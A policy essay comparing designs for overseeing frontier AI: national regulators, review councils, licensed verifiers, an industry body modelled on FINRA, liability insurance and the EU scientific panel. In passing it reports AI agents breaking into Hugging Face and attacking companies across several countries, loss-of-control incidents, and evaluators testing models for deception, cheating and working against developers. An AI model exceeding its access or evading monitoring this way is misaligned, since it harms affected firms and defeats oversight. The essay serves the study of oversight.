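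Britain's AISI can test models only when developers cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that this guarantees neither access before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It wants a bill in the next parliamentary session under which ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would give them technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the resulting requirements.

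The committee would require developers of designated high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence and give outside evaluators meaningful access. The regulator could order independent verification of those claims. Before release, a developer would have to produce a safety assessment for independent scrutiny, and a material change in the system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new one. The regulator could delay or prohibit a release or suspend a service. It could also pause high-risk training, because the committee wants the safeguards to apply during development as well.

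This is stronger than current European law, which requires no such review before release. It is also fairly close to having a review council, since a technical body separate from the regulator supplies evidence. But AISI would advise the ministers who set the limits, whereas a review council would advise the regulator on whether a particular developer's promises meet those limits.

Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants a simpler arrangement. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, its chair, Alex Sobel, calls for a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. The two committees disagree about whether ministers or the regulator should make the most political of these decisions.

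The government came closest to answering the Commons report on 30 November, when Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, which they can decline. 10 Downing Street also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objecting that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, ministers had two months to answer the human rights committee. If the same period applies to the Commons report, a formal reply may come in January 2027.

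### ControlAI's combined institute and regulator

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes making AISI the regulator, with legal authority to license AI development. LabourList's opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) also favours AISI as the regulator because it already has the technical expertise.

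Under ControlAI's plan, a developer would need a licence to train any model above 10^25 operations, a tenth of ARI's threshold. To get one, it would submit detailed plans for reducing risk that match the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including procedures for shutting a system down. The regulator would therefore judge those commitments before training, when the developer has the least invested in a particular model. Large data centres and companies building applications on a licensed model would need separate licences.

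An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown, and a Scientific Advisory Group would give it expert advice. The plan would also prohibit some AI outright, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that develops other AI. If Parliament enacted these bans, it would decide much of what counts as acceptable risk before the regulator issued any licences.

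ControlAI's version for the United States would turn the American institute into an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce. The president would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them for staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. The agency could be funded by fees from the companies it regulates.

| Proposal | Who sets acceptable risk | Who supplies expertise | Who enforces |
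|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | The regulator, within limits in the law | Its own examiners, with contributions from government technical staff, developers and independent researchers | The regulator |
| Commons committee | Ministers | AISI, with outside evaluators checking developers' claims | A new regulator separate from AISI |
| ControlAI (UK) | AI Security Board, alongside listed bans | AISI and a Scientific Advisory Group | AISI |

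### Does a separate adviser blur responsibility?

A council could give both the regulator and the experts an excuse. Suppose the council finds a framework adequate, the regulator agrees, and the model then causes serious harm. The regulator can say that it followed the experts, and the experts can say that they only gave advice. If the regulator had judged the framework alone, the public would know that the regulator was to blame.

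The council might also have too little effect to be worth the trouble. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She was criticising a White House plan under which a review might not block a release, but a council would have the same weakness if the regulator could quietly ignore its opinions.

Supporters of a council can answer that a single body hides disagreements. If a regulator's scientists think a framework is too weak and its leaders approve it anyway, outsiders may see only the approval. A published opinion and a comply-or-explain rule would make that disagreement public. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee thinks the public should be able to find out who decides on the limits, what evidence they rely on, how to challenge a decision, and who steps in after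 a breach. A council could make the evidence clearer without changing who sets the limits.

Under ARI's design, examiners would judge adequacy against minimum standards that the regulator has already published, so the regulator would make much of the decision about acceptable risk earlier, when it writes those standards. A council could advise on whether a framework meets the standards. This would fit ARI's design and its objection to delegating the judgement, because the regulator would still decide.

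ARI could reply that no written standard covers every case and that whoever fills the gaps is making policy. This is a good reason for a council to identify the questions the standard doesn't cover and hand them back. The problem is much more serious under laws like California's, where a council would have to invent the standard and so choose the acceptable level of risk itself.

The democratic argument is strong against giving a council a binding veto but weak against letting it publish an opinion. Its strength also depends on how closely voters control the regulator. The commissioners in ControlAI's American proposal would serve staggered terms, so one election wouldn't replace them all, and voters would have little more direct control over them than over a council with fixed terms.

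Closer political control also has a problem, because elections decide many things at once. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, while their president opposes binding AI regulation. AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the voter backlash in November 2026. If a council published its opinion, voters could at least see more easily what their government had chosen.

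### Can one agency build expertise and judge its own decisions?

The practical argument for a single agency is that there are too few experts to staff two. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which also owns almost 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. A regulator and a council would compete for the people who remain. The Commons committee's separate regulator also has this drawback, unless it can rely on AISI for most of the technical work.

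ARI believes the government can maintain the necessary expertise if it gets dedicated funding and special authority over hiring and pay. As the number of examinations grows, ARI expects the government to run short of capacity, not competence. Recent American experience makes this view look optimistic. *What Should Be Done*, an article in the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes how the Trump administration revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable in June 2026 over security fears, and how OpenAI then appeared to limit GPT-5.6 to a few companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what standard a developer had to meet. Ball knew of no one in the administration with experience of frontier AI. Officials had fired the new head of the American institute within days of hiring him, and its other staff were reportedly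 under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

ARI's published standards would supply the missing criteria. They wouldn't protect the staff, and anyone seeking to influence decisions would have only one agency to target. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, objects to licensing partly because both the industry and anti-AI groups would put pressure on a body with that much power. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the government to build more technical capacity but warn against a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

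The regulator's mistakes might also go unnoticed. Under ARI's plan, the same authority would write the standard, examine developers against it and use the results to write the next one. If the standard relied on a poor test for loss of control, every developer might pass, and the examiners' reports would make the standard look successful. The plan offers some protection by having the regulator consider independent research in each cycle. The law would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review each function before then. But that review could come years after the regulator adopted a bad test.

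A council could raise the problem before the regulator applied the standard to a developer. A few senior experts could ask a technical institute to repeat the tests that matter, so the council wouldn't need a second laboratory. That works if the institute is separate from the regulator, as the Commons committee wants. If the institute is the regulator, as ControlAI proposes, the council would have to check the regulator's judgement using the regulator's own tests, or pay for others.

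## The case for private reviewers, industry bodies and insurers

Most people who know how to test a frontier model work for developers or for the small organisations that evaluate them. Governments could try to hire these people, but it might be easier to let private bodies do the reviewing under state supervision.

One argument for industry-run bodies is that they can more easily be set up to pay what AI engineers earn. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Congress could let a regulator pay that much, fund it from industry fees and exempt it from agencies' slow rulemaking procedures. But Thomas observes that Congress has never given a direct regulator all three, while it has repeatedly given them to industry-run bodies in fields such as finance and electricity.

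Supporters also expect private reviewers to keep up better with the technology. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises their argument that rules fixed in advance can't keep pace as models change. Events in the summer of 2026 give this some support. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers published their report in late August, while the American government was still discussing what kind of regulator it wanted.

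Private review could take four forms, which give the power to decide to different people.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who picks the reviewer | Who could stop a model | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluators | The developer | The developer | The developer | Under way at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Licensed verification organisations | Government sets outcomes, verifiers choose methods | Usually the developer | Government, if the law lets it act on a bad report | Pilot in Connecticut, bill in Congress, reported law in California |
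| Self-regulatory organisation | The industry body, with a government supervisor's approval | The body assigns its own staff | The body or its supervisor | Proposals only |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer, through the conditions of the policy | The insurer | Insurers, by refusing cover that the law requires | Proposals only |

### Evaluators who work by invitation

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 100 experts then signed a letter asking for such evaluators in every frontier company. One of them, David Duvenaud, a former team lead at Anthropic, told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts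 back call for independent watchdogs*, that evaluators need deep access, protection from retaliation and freedom from political capture.

Later that month President Trump and executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers of control: each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an independent external auditor or evaluator, and has a board committee oversee the whole system.

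The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it specifies no common auditor or single testing method, and the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as the company intended. That is close to a compliance review, which a company with weak standards can pass.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

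Altman's promise took a more definite form on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions, and to judge whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and the two plan a second assessment of the company's monitoring.
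- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

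Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and can read their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves each member of the team and can request redactions of confidential information before publication. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although the complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce keeps editorial control and may say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

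Transluce says plainly that this is not employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

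Both criticisms are fair, but the pilot is still useful. Apollo and Transluce can test evidence that a regulator would otherwise have to accept unchecked. Transluce's work also comes close to one part of an adequacy review, because a framework can't be adequate if its tests miss deception. But none of the four is asked to decide whether OpenAI's thresholds leave the public with an acceptable risk. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also a serious gap, because an unreleased model took part in the July attack.

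### What evaluators get from the companies they assess

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and desks. METR also takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from some free use of the companies' products, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR has disclosed that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

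In mid-September, Anthropic chose a different kind of partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's evaluators will have access similar to that of employees, but another part of Accenture already works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to large firms. An unfavourable finding could therefore put that work at risk as well as the evaluation contract. According to NPR, neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest.

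An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still need its goodwill, because the company decides how much time and access the evaluator gets. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before release, but it got four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that this will change only when the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

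METR's part in the Hugging Face review shows that reviewers can depend on a developer for access even when no fee is involved. Two METR staff and one researcher from another nonprofit first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement than human researchers. They still established the scale of the attack, which is a good deal for three people to do in six days. But nobody could have required OpenAI to invite them back after the first two days.

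Giving reviewers a legal right to enter, for a period they set, would remove more of this dependence than only banning them from taking developers' money, which would leave most of it in place.

In September, OpenAI also published seven principles for outside assessments in general. One of them gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use. It makes less sense for a finding that a threshold is too high, because publishing that finding would not help an attacker and delaying it would help only the company.

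### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the story as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

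Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

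Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a claim that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. According to KJZZ, Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had once needed this access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI disputes all of this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, including a serious breach of trust that the researchers' public letter did not mention. They said the firings had nothing to do with the researchers raising concerns. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than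 once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not publicly described the further breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. Mowshowitz sympathizes with the researchers but accepts that OpenAI could have good reasons it can't easily disclose. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for cutting ties with METR, but METR is one of the four November assessors. Korbak still sees the November terms as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise, and he has a point about the access.

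The three had asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Under Apollo's terms, its team may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees now have a clearer rule, but someone who thinks management is hiding a problem can't discuss it with Apollo without management finding out. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers at least know that the question is open.

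### Licensed verifiers and the choice of referee

A law could require developers to accept review and set the terms of access. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed one version, which she calls regulatory markets. The government sets the safety outcomes it wants, licenses private verifiers to check developers against them, and holds the verifiers accountable. Developers must hire a licensed verifier but can choose which one, so the verifiers compete. Dean Ball, who opposes a powerful AI licensing agency, has argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation.

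Suppose the government decides that a released model must not give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. If one verifier finds an equally good but faster test for this, developers will prefer it, and other verifiers will copy it without waiting for a change in regulation.

Several governments are trying or considering the idea:

- Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that creates a pilot lasting several years. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability.
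- In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make such reviews compulsory for the largest developers, with reports going to federal overseers. OpenAI supports the bill.
- Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.
- California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have the attorney general accredit private standard-setters. Developers that met their standards would gain protection from some lawsuits. LawAI wrote that the bill had failed, but its essay predates reports that the governor signed it in September 2026.

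As introduced in 2025, a related Californian bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct.

LawAI's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay the verifier. A developer choosing between two licensed verifiers may prefer the one with the better method, but it may also prefer the one that asks fewer questions, in which case competition rewards leniency. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

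Supporters can answer that a verifier caught being lenient would lose its licence. That threat works well when bad verification quickly leads to visible failures. If a firm certified faulty lifts, people would soon get stuck in them. But safety frameworks deal mostly with events that may never have happened, so a lenient verifier and a strict one could have identical records for years. To tell them apart, the government would have to repeat their tests, which would require the expertise that the private market was supposed to replace. This is probably the most serious problem with regulatory markets for catastrophic risk, and it would remain even if developers did not choose the verifier.

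The choice of verifier is easier to fix. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would pick and pay the assessors. They estimate that 0.05 percent of each developer's capital spending on general-purpose AI would come to $10 million to $50 million per company. At Thomas's figure for salaries, each company's contribution would pay for ten to fifty engineers. Assessors would also rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference. ARI's plan addresses the same problem in its final phase by having the government assign one of the two verifiers.

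Someone must also act on a bad report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own, and that companies must have a duty to fix what the testers find. Illinois' yearly audits, for example, will produce a public report, but the auditor can't order the company to fix anything.

### An industry body on the FINRA model

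A self-regulatory organisation would have its own staff examine developers, so no company could pick its examiner. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Thomas proposed such a body for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one in July and said he wanted it running before the end of the year. Bloomberg then reported, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. The body's tests, its funding and the extent of the SEC's involvement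 were still unclear.

In mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing an industry standards body that would test models before release. Two weeks later the White House endorsed the voluntary accord, which creates no such body.

Thomas fills in much of what these proposals leave out.

Every developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join the industry body. The government supervisor would control this threshold, because established companies have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote. Companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would answer directly to the supervisor.

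Members would elect the industry's governors on the board, rather than each company getting a seat. Independent governors, who could have no material business relationship with a member, would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.) They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas considers this important because the president can now dismiss the heads of federal agencies at will.

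Technical staff would draft the rules with help from experts on loan from member companies, and the board would approve them. Each rule would then need the supervisor's approval, partly because American constitutional doctrine does not let a private body make binding rules alone. The supervisor could also request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. Thomas expects that without this threat, the body would write one acceptable set of rules and stop.

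Examiners would audit developers from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before any deployment, including internal use. Most disputes would end in a settlement. A developer that lost a formal case could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The supervisor could also enforce the rules itself and would handle major actions, such as suspending a released model.

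The law would fund the review through a levy on companies that sell computing power, set as a percentage of spending on it, with an upper and a lower limit. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so the levy would reach even foreign models running on American computers. No developer could threaten to stop paying because it disliked a decision.

The levy is probably the best part of the design, because the reviewer's income doesn't depend on satisfying the developer. A review council could use a levy just as well.

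The independent majority is weaker than it looks. A new independent governor would need the support of majorities of both the sitting independent governors and the industry's governors. Thomas wants this so that the industry respects the people chosen. But if the industry held ten seats, as at FINRA, five of its governors could block any candidate by withholding support. Developers could therefore keep strict candidates off the board, even though they would no longer choose who conducts each review.

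Thomas also expects companies to support enforcement because each wants its rivals examined. That seems right when a rule burdens one company more than another. The argument fails when all the companies want the same thing, such as a high threshold for pausing development. No company gains from complaining about a threshold that suits them all, and experts on loan from these companies would help to draft it.

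The supervisor is the main protection against this, since it can reject a weak rule and write a stronger one, but it needs to recognize when a rule is weak. Thomas would build the supervisor from the part of the American testing institute that evaluates models, but that institute lost its new head and much of its capacity to work in 2026. A review council could help by publishing an opinion on each proposed rule before the supervisor approves it, much as it would on a developer's framework.

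All of this needs legislation. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that exempts developers from antitrust law while they write common tests. The government could then buy AI only from companies that meet the approved standards.

### Could insurers price a catastrophe?

LawAI would replace hired verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that judges a developer too leniently loses its own money when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to be strict that a hired auditor lacks. The insurer could inspect the developer, charge more for weak safeguards and refuse cover if the developer won't fix them, which would work like a ban if the law required cover.

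Industry has combined inspection with insurance before. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices, among other things. There were many boilers, and one explosion did not cause others, but Koivula and Tlaie warn that the possible harms of AI are systemic and global, which makes it harder for insurers to reward safety in the same way.

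Some AI losses resemble boiler accidents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If incidents of this size are that frequent, insurers can learn which practices prevent them and set premiums accordingly. Better containment of agents would also reduce the chance of a much larger accident.

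Insurance gives weaker incentives to prevent catastrophes, because the damage can far exceed what a policy covers. Suppose a developer has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its policy covers $10 billion. The expected damage to the public is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $10 million. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would save the public $500 million a year on average but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have little reason to demand it. The developer might owe the remaining $990 billion, but it could pay only until it went bankrupt.

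The insurer also has to estimate the probability of an accident. If a type of accident has never happened in n years of observation, we can be 95 percent confident only that its yearly chance is below about 3/n. To show from experience that the chance is below one in a thousand, an insurer would need about 3,000 accident-free years of operation. Twelve developers would need 250 calendar years to accumulate that many between them, and the calculation assumes that the risk stays constant even though the models keep changing. Insurers also have little experience of the worst earthquakes and hurricanes, but they can estimate those risks with physical models. They can't yet turn tests of AI models into probabilities in this way.

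Pooling many customers normally protects an insurer from bad luck. If N customers each have an independent chance p of the same loss, the typical variation in total claims, as a share of the average, is √((1 − p)/(Np)). For a million drivers who each have a 5 percent chance of a claim, this is about 0.4 percent, so the insurer knows almost exactly what it will pay. For twelve developers who each have a one in a thousand chance, the variation is about nine times the average. It would be larger if their risks were linked, for example because one method of attack worked on all their models.

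To be certain of paying all twelve policies at once, an insurer would therefore have to hold $120 billion in capital. If investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for putting this money at risk, each developer would pay $500 million for the capital and only $10 million for its expected losses. A developer that halved its risk would lower its premium by about 1 percent. Insurers that also cover storms and earthquakes could hold less capital for AI policies, because these disasters rarely coincide with an AI accident, and this would reduce the charge for capital. But that charge would still make up much of the premium, so a careful developer would save little.

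The arrangement also depends on liability law. An insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible, so Koivula and Tlaie want the law to specify clearly who is responsible for harm from advanced AI. SB 813 would give insurers less reason to inspect, because the more a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, the less its insurer stands to lose.

American nuclear law offers a partial solution. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident at any plant. The law also caps their total liability. A similar pool for AI would give developers a financial reason to care about each other's safeguards. The public would still bear losses above the cap, so the government could not leave insurers to decide which safeguards are enough to prevent those losses.

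## The case for review above the national level

Losses that no insurer will cover can also fall outside the country that regulates the developer. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, listed incidents in which developers and outside evaluators had lost control of AI agents. The agents had attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The developers she named are all owned by American companies, so most of the countries at risk have no say over the officials who oversee those developers most directly.

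### Why one country's review may not be enough

No single company or country sees enough AI incidents to identify every emerging pattern, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. If the same method of escaping a test environment worked at one company in California and another in London, two national reviewers might each record an isolated accident.

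One country's decision can also affect users everywhere. An American order in June 2026 disabled Anthropic's model Fable and a second model worldwide for 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). Foreign governments had no formal part in the decisions to withdraw and restore the models.

A developer's home country may also be too lenient. Suppose (the figures are invented) that releasing a model would bring the home country $50 billion in profits, taxes and better services, and the rest of the world $20 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion, spread across countries in proportion to their economies. If the home country has a quarter of the world economy, it bears $25 billion of that harm. It allows the release because it expects a net gain of $25 billion, although the world as a whole can expect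 a net loss of $30 billion.

An international body could make the opposite mistake. If the expected harm were only $60 billion, the release would benefit the world by $10 billion. But the other countries would bear $45 billion of harm and receive $20 billion of benefits, so they would vote against it. These cases support having an international body estimate the harm wherever it falls more strongly than they support letting its member states vote on releases.

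The shortage of experts is another reason for review above the national level. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, asks in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* how realistic it is to expect countries as small as Malta and Cyprus each to have one expert fully prepared for work on the most advanced AI. A country that struggles to find one such expert can't staff a review council. Euronews (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the UN's panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. Many governments must either draw on shared expertise or rely on the developer.

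### Why governments may refuse

A government that accepts outside review gives up some control over an industry it may consider vital to its economy and defence. It also has to share secrets. To judge whether OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model are strong enough, a reviewer would need to know which attacks the model can carry out and how the company protects its weights. The United States would be unlikely to want to share this information with experts from rival states.

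Reviewing safety frameworks would be harder in one way than the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors can measure and count uranium without learning how to build a bomb, whereas a framework reviewer would be asking for the sensitive information itself.

International bodies are also slow, especially if governments must agree on the text. Tucker and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a warning, because governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). Some developers would revise their frameworks several times between one report and the next.

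The hardest problem is gaining power over the states where the main developers are based. When 20 countries called for stronger international oversight in September 2026, neither the United States nor China signed. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that their absence left it unclear whether global rules could work. The signatories could restrict models in their own markets, which would matter to companies that want to sell there, but they could not stop a training run in the United States or China.

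### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union already has an expert body above the national level with a formal role in enforcing a law on frontier models. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a scientific panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The panel advises the AI Office on classifying and evaluating models and alerts it to systemic risks. National authorities in small and large member states can also ask for the panel's help, although the AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses.

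The Commission appointed 60 members to the panel, the most the regulation allows. It took applications from June to September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve for two years and can be reappointed.

The Commission selects the panel's members for their expertise, but within national quotas. It must appoint at least one and at most three people from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that a qualified person applies and that the panel still covers the fields it needs. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. Zenner writes that member states pressed for the quotas when the Commission needed their approval for the regulation. He would have preferred the Commission to seek out the leading researchers, especially those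 with experience testing advanced models independently.

Of the 60 members on the European Commission's published list, 49 come from quota countries, one more than the minimum, and every EU country has a member. The other eleven include two Americans, a Chinese researcher and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's panel. So the quotas left few seats for outsiders but did not exclude prominent ones.

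The rules on conflicts of interest are fairly strict. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and update the declaration if anything changes. The Commission publishes the declarations, and members who break these rules can lose their seats.

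These rules focus on a member's own ties. An expert whose employer evaluates a developer's models, as Apollo and METR do for OpenAI, would have to declare this but might still be eligible. The Commission considers possible conflicts again when it assigns members to a task. The world has so few independent evaluators that excluding everyone who works for one would probably deprive the panel of some of its best members.

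The panel is less independent of the regulator than of the companies. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. It pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so a member who prepares an alert on their own initiative is apparently unpaid for that work. A review council that had to criticise a regulator's plans would need its own staff and budget.

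### How an alert works

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations meet those conditions. Such an alert could lead the Commission to place a model under the stricter duties for the first time.

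An alert must identify a contact at the provider and explain the facts and the reasons for concern. A simple majority of all the panel's members, at least 31 of 60, must support it. The panel then sends it to the AI Office through a secure channel.

The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to use its enforcement powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it asks for more information, the two weeks begin when it receives that information. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, where the member states sit, and three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures. Otherwise, it closes the alert.

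Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so the AI Office could close the alert without acting even if 60 experts all agreed that a model was dangerous. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses a request for information but not when it closes an alert, which makes the arrangement weaker than "comply or explain". The panel must generally publish its opinions and recommendations, subject to confidentiality, but the regulation does not expressly require it to publish alerts.

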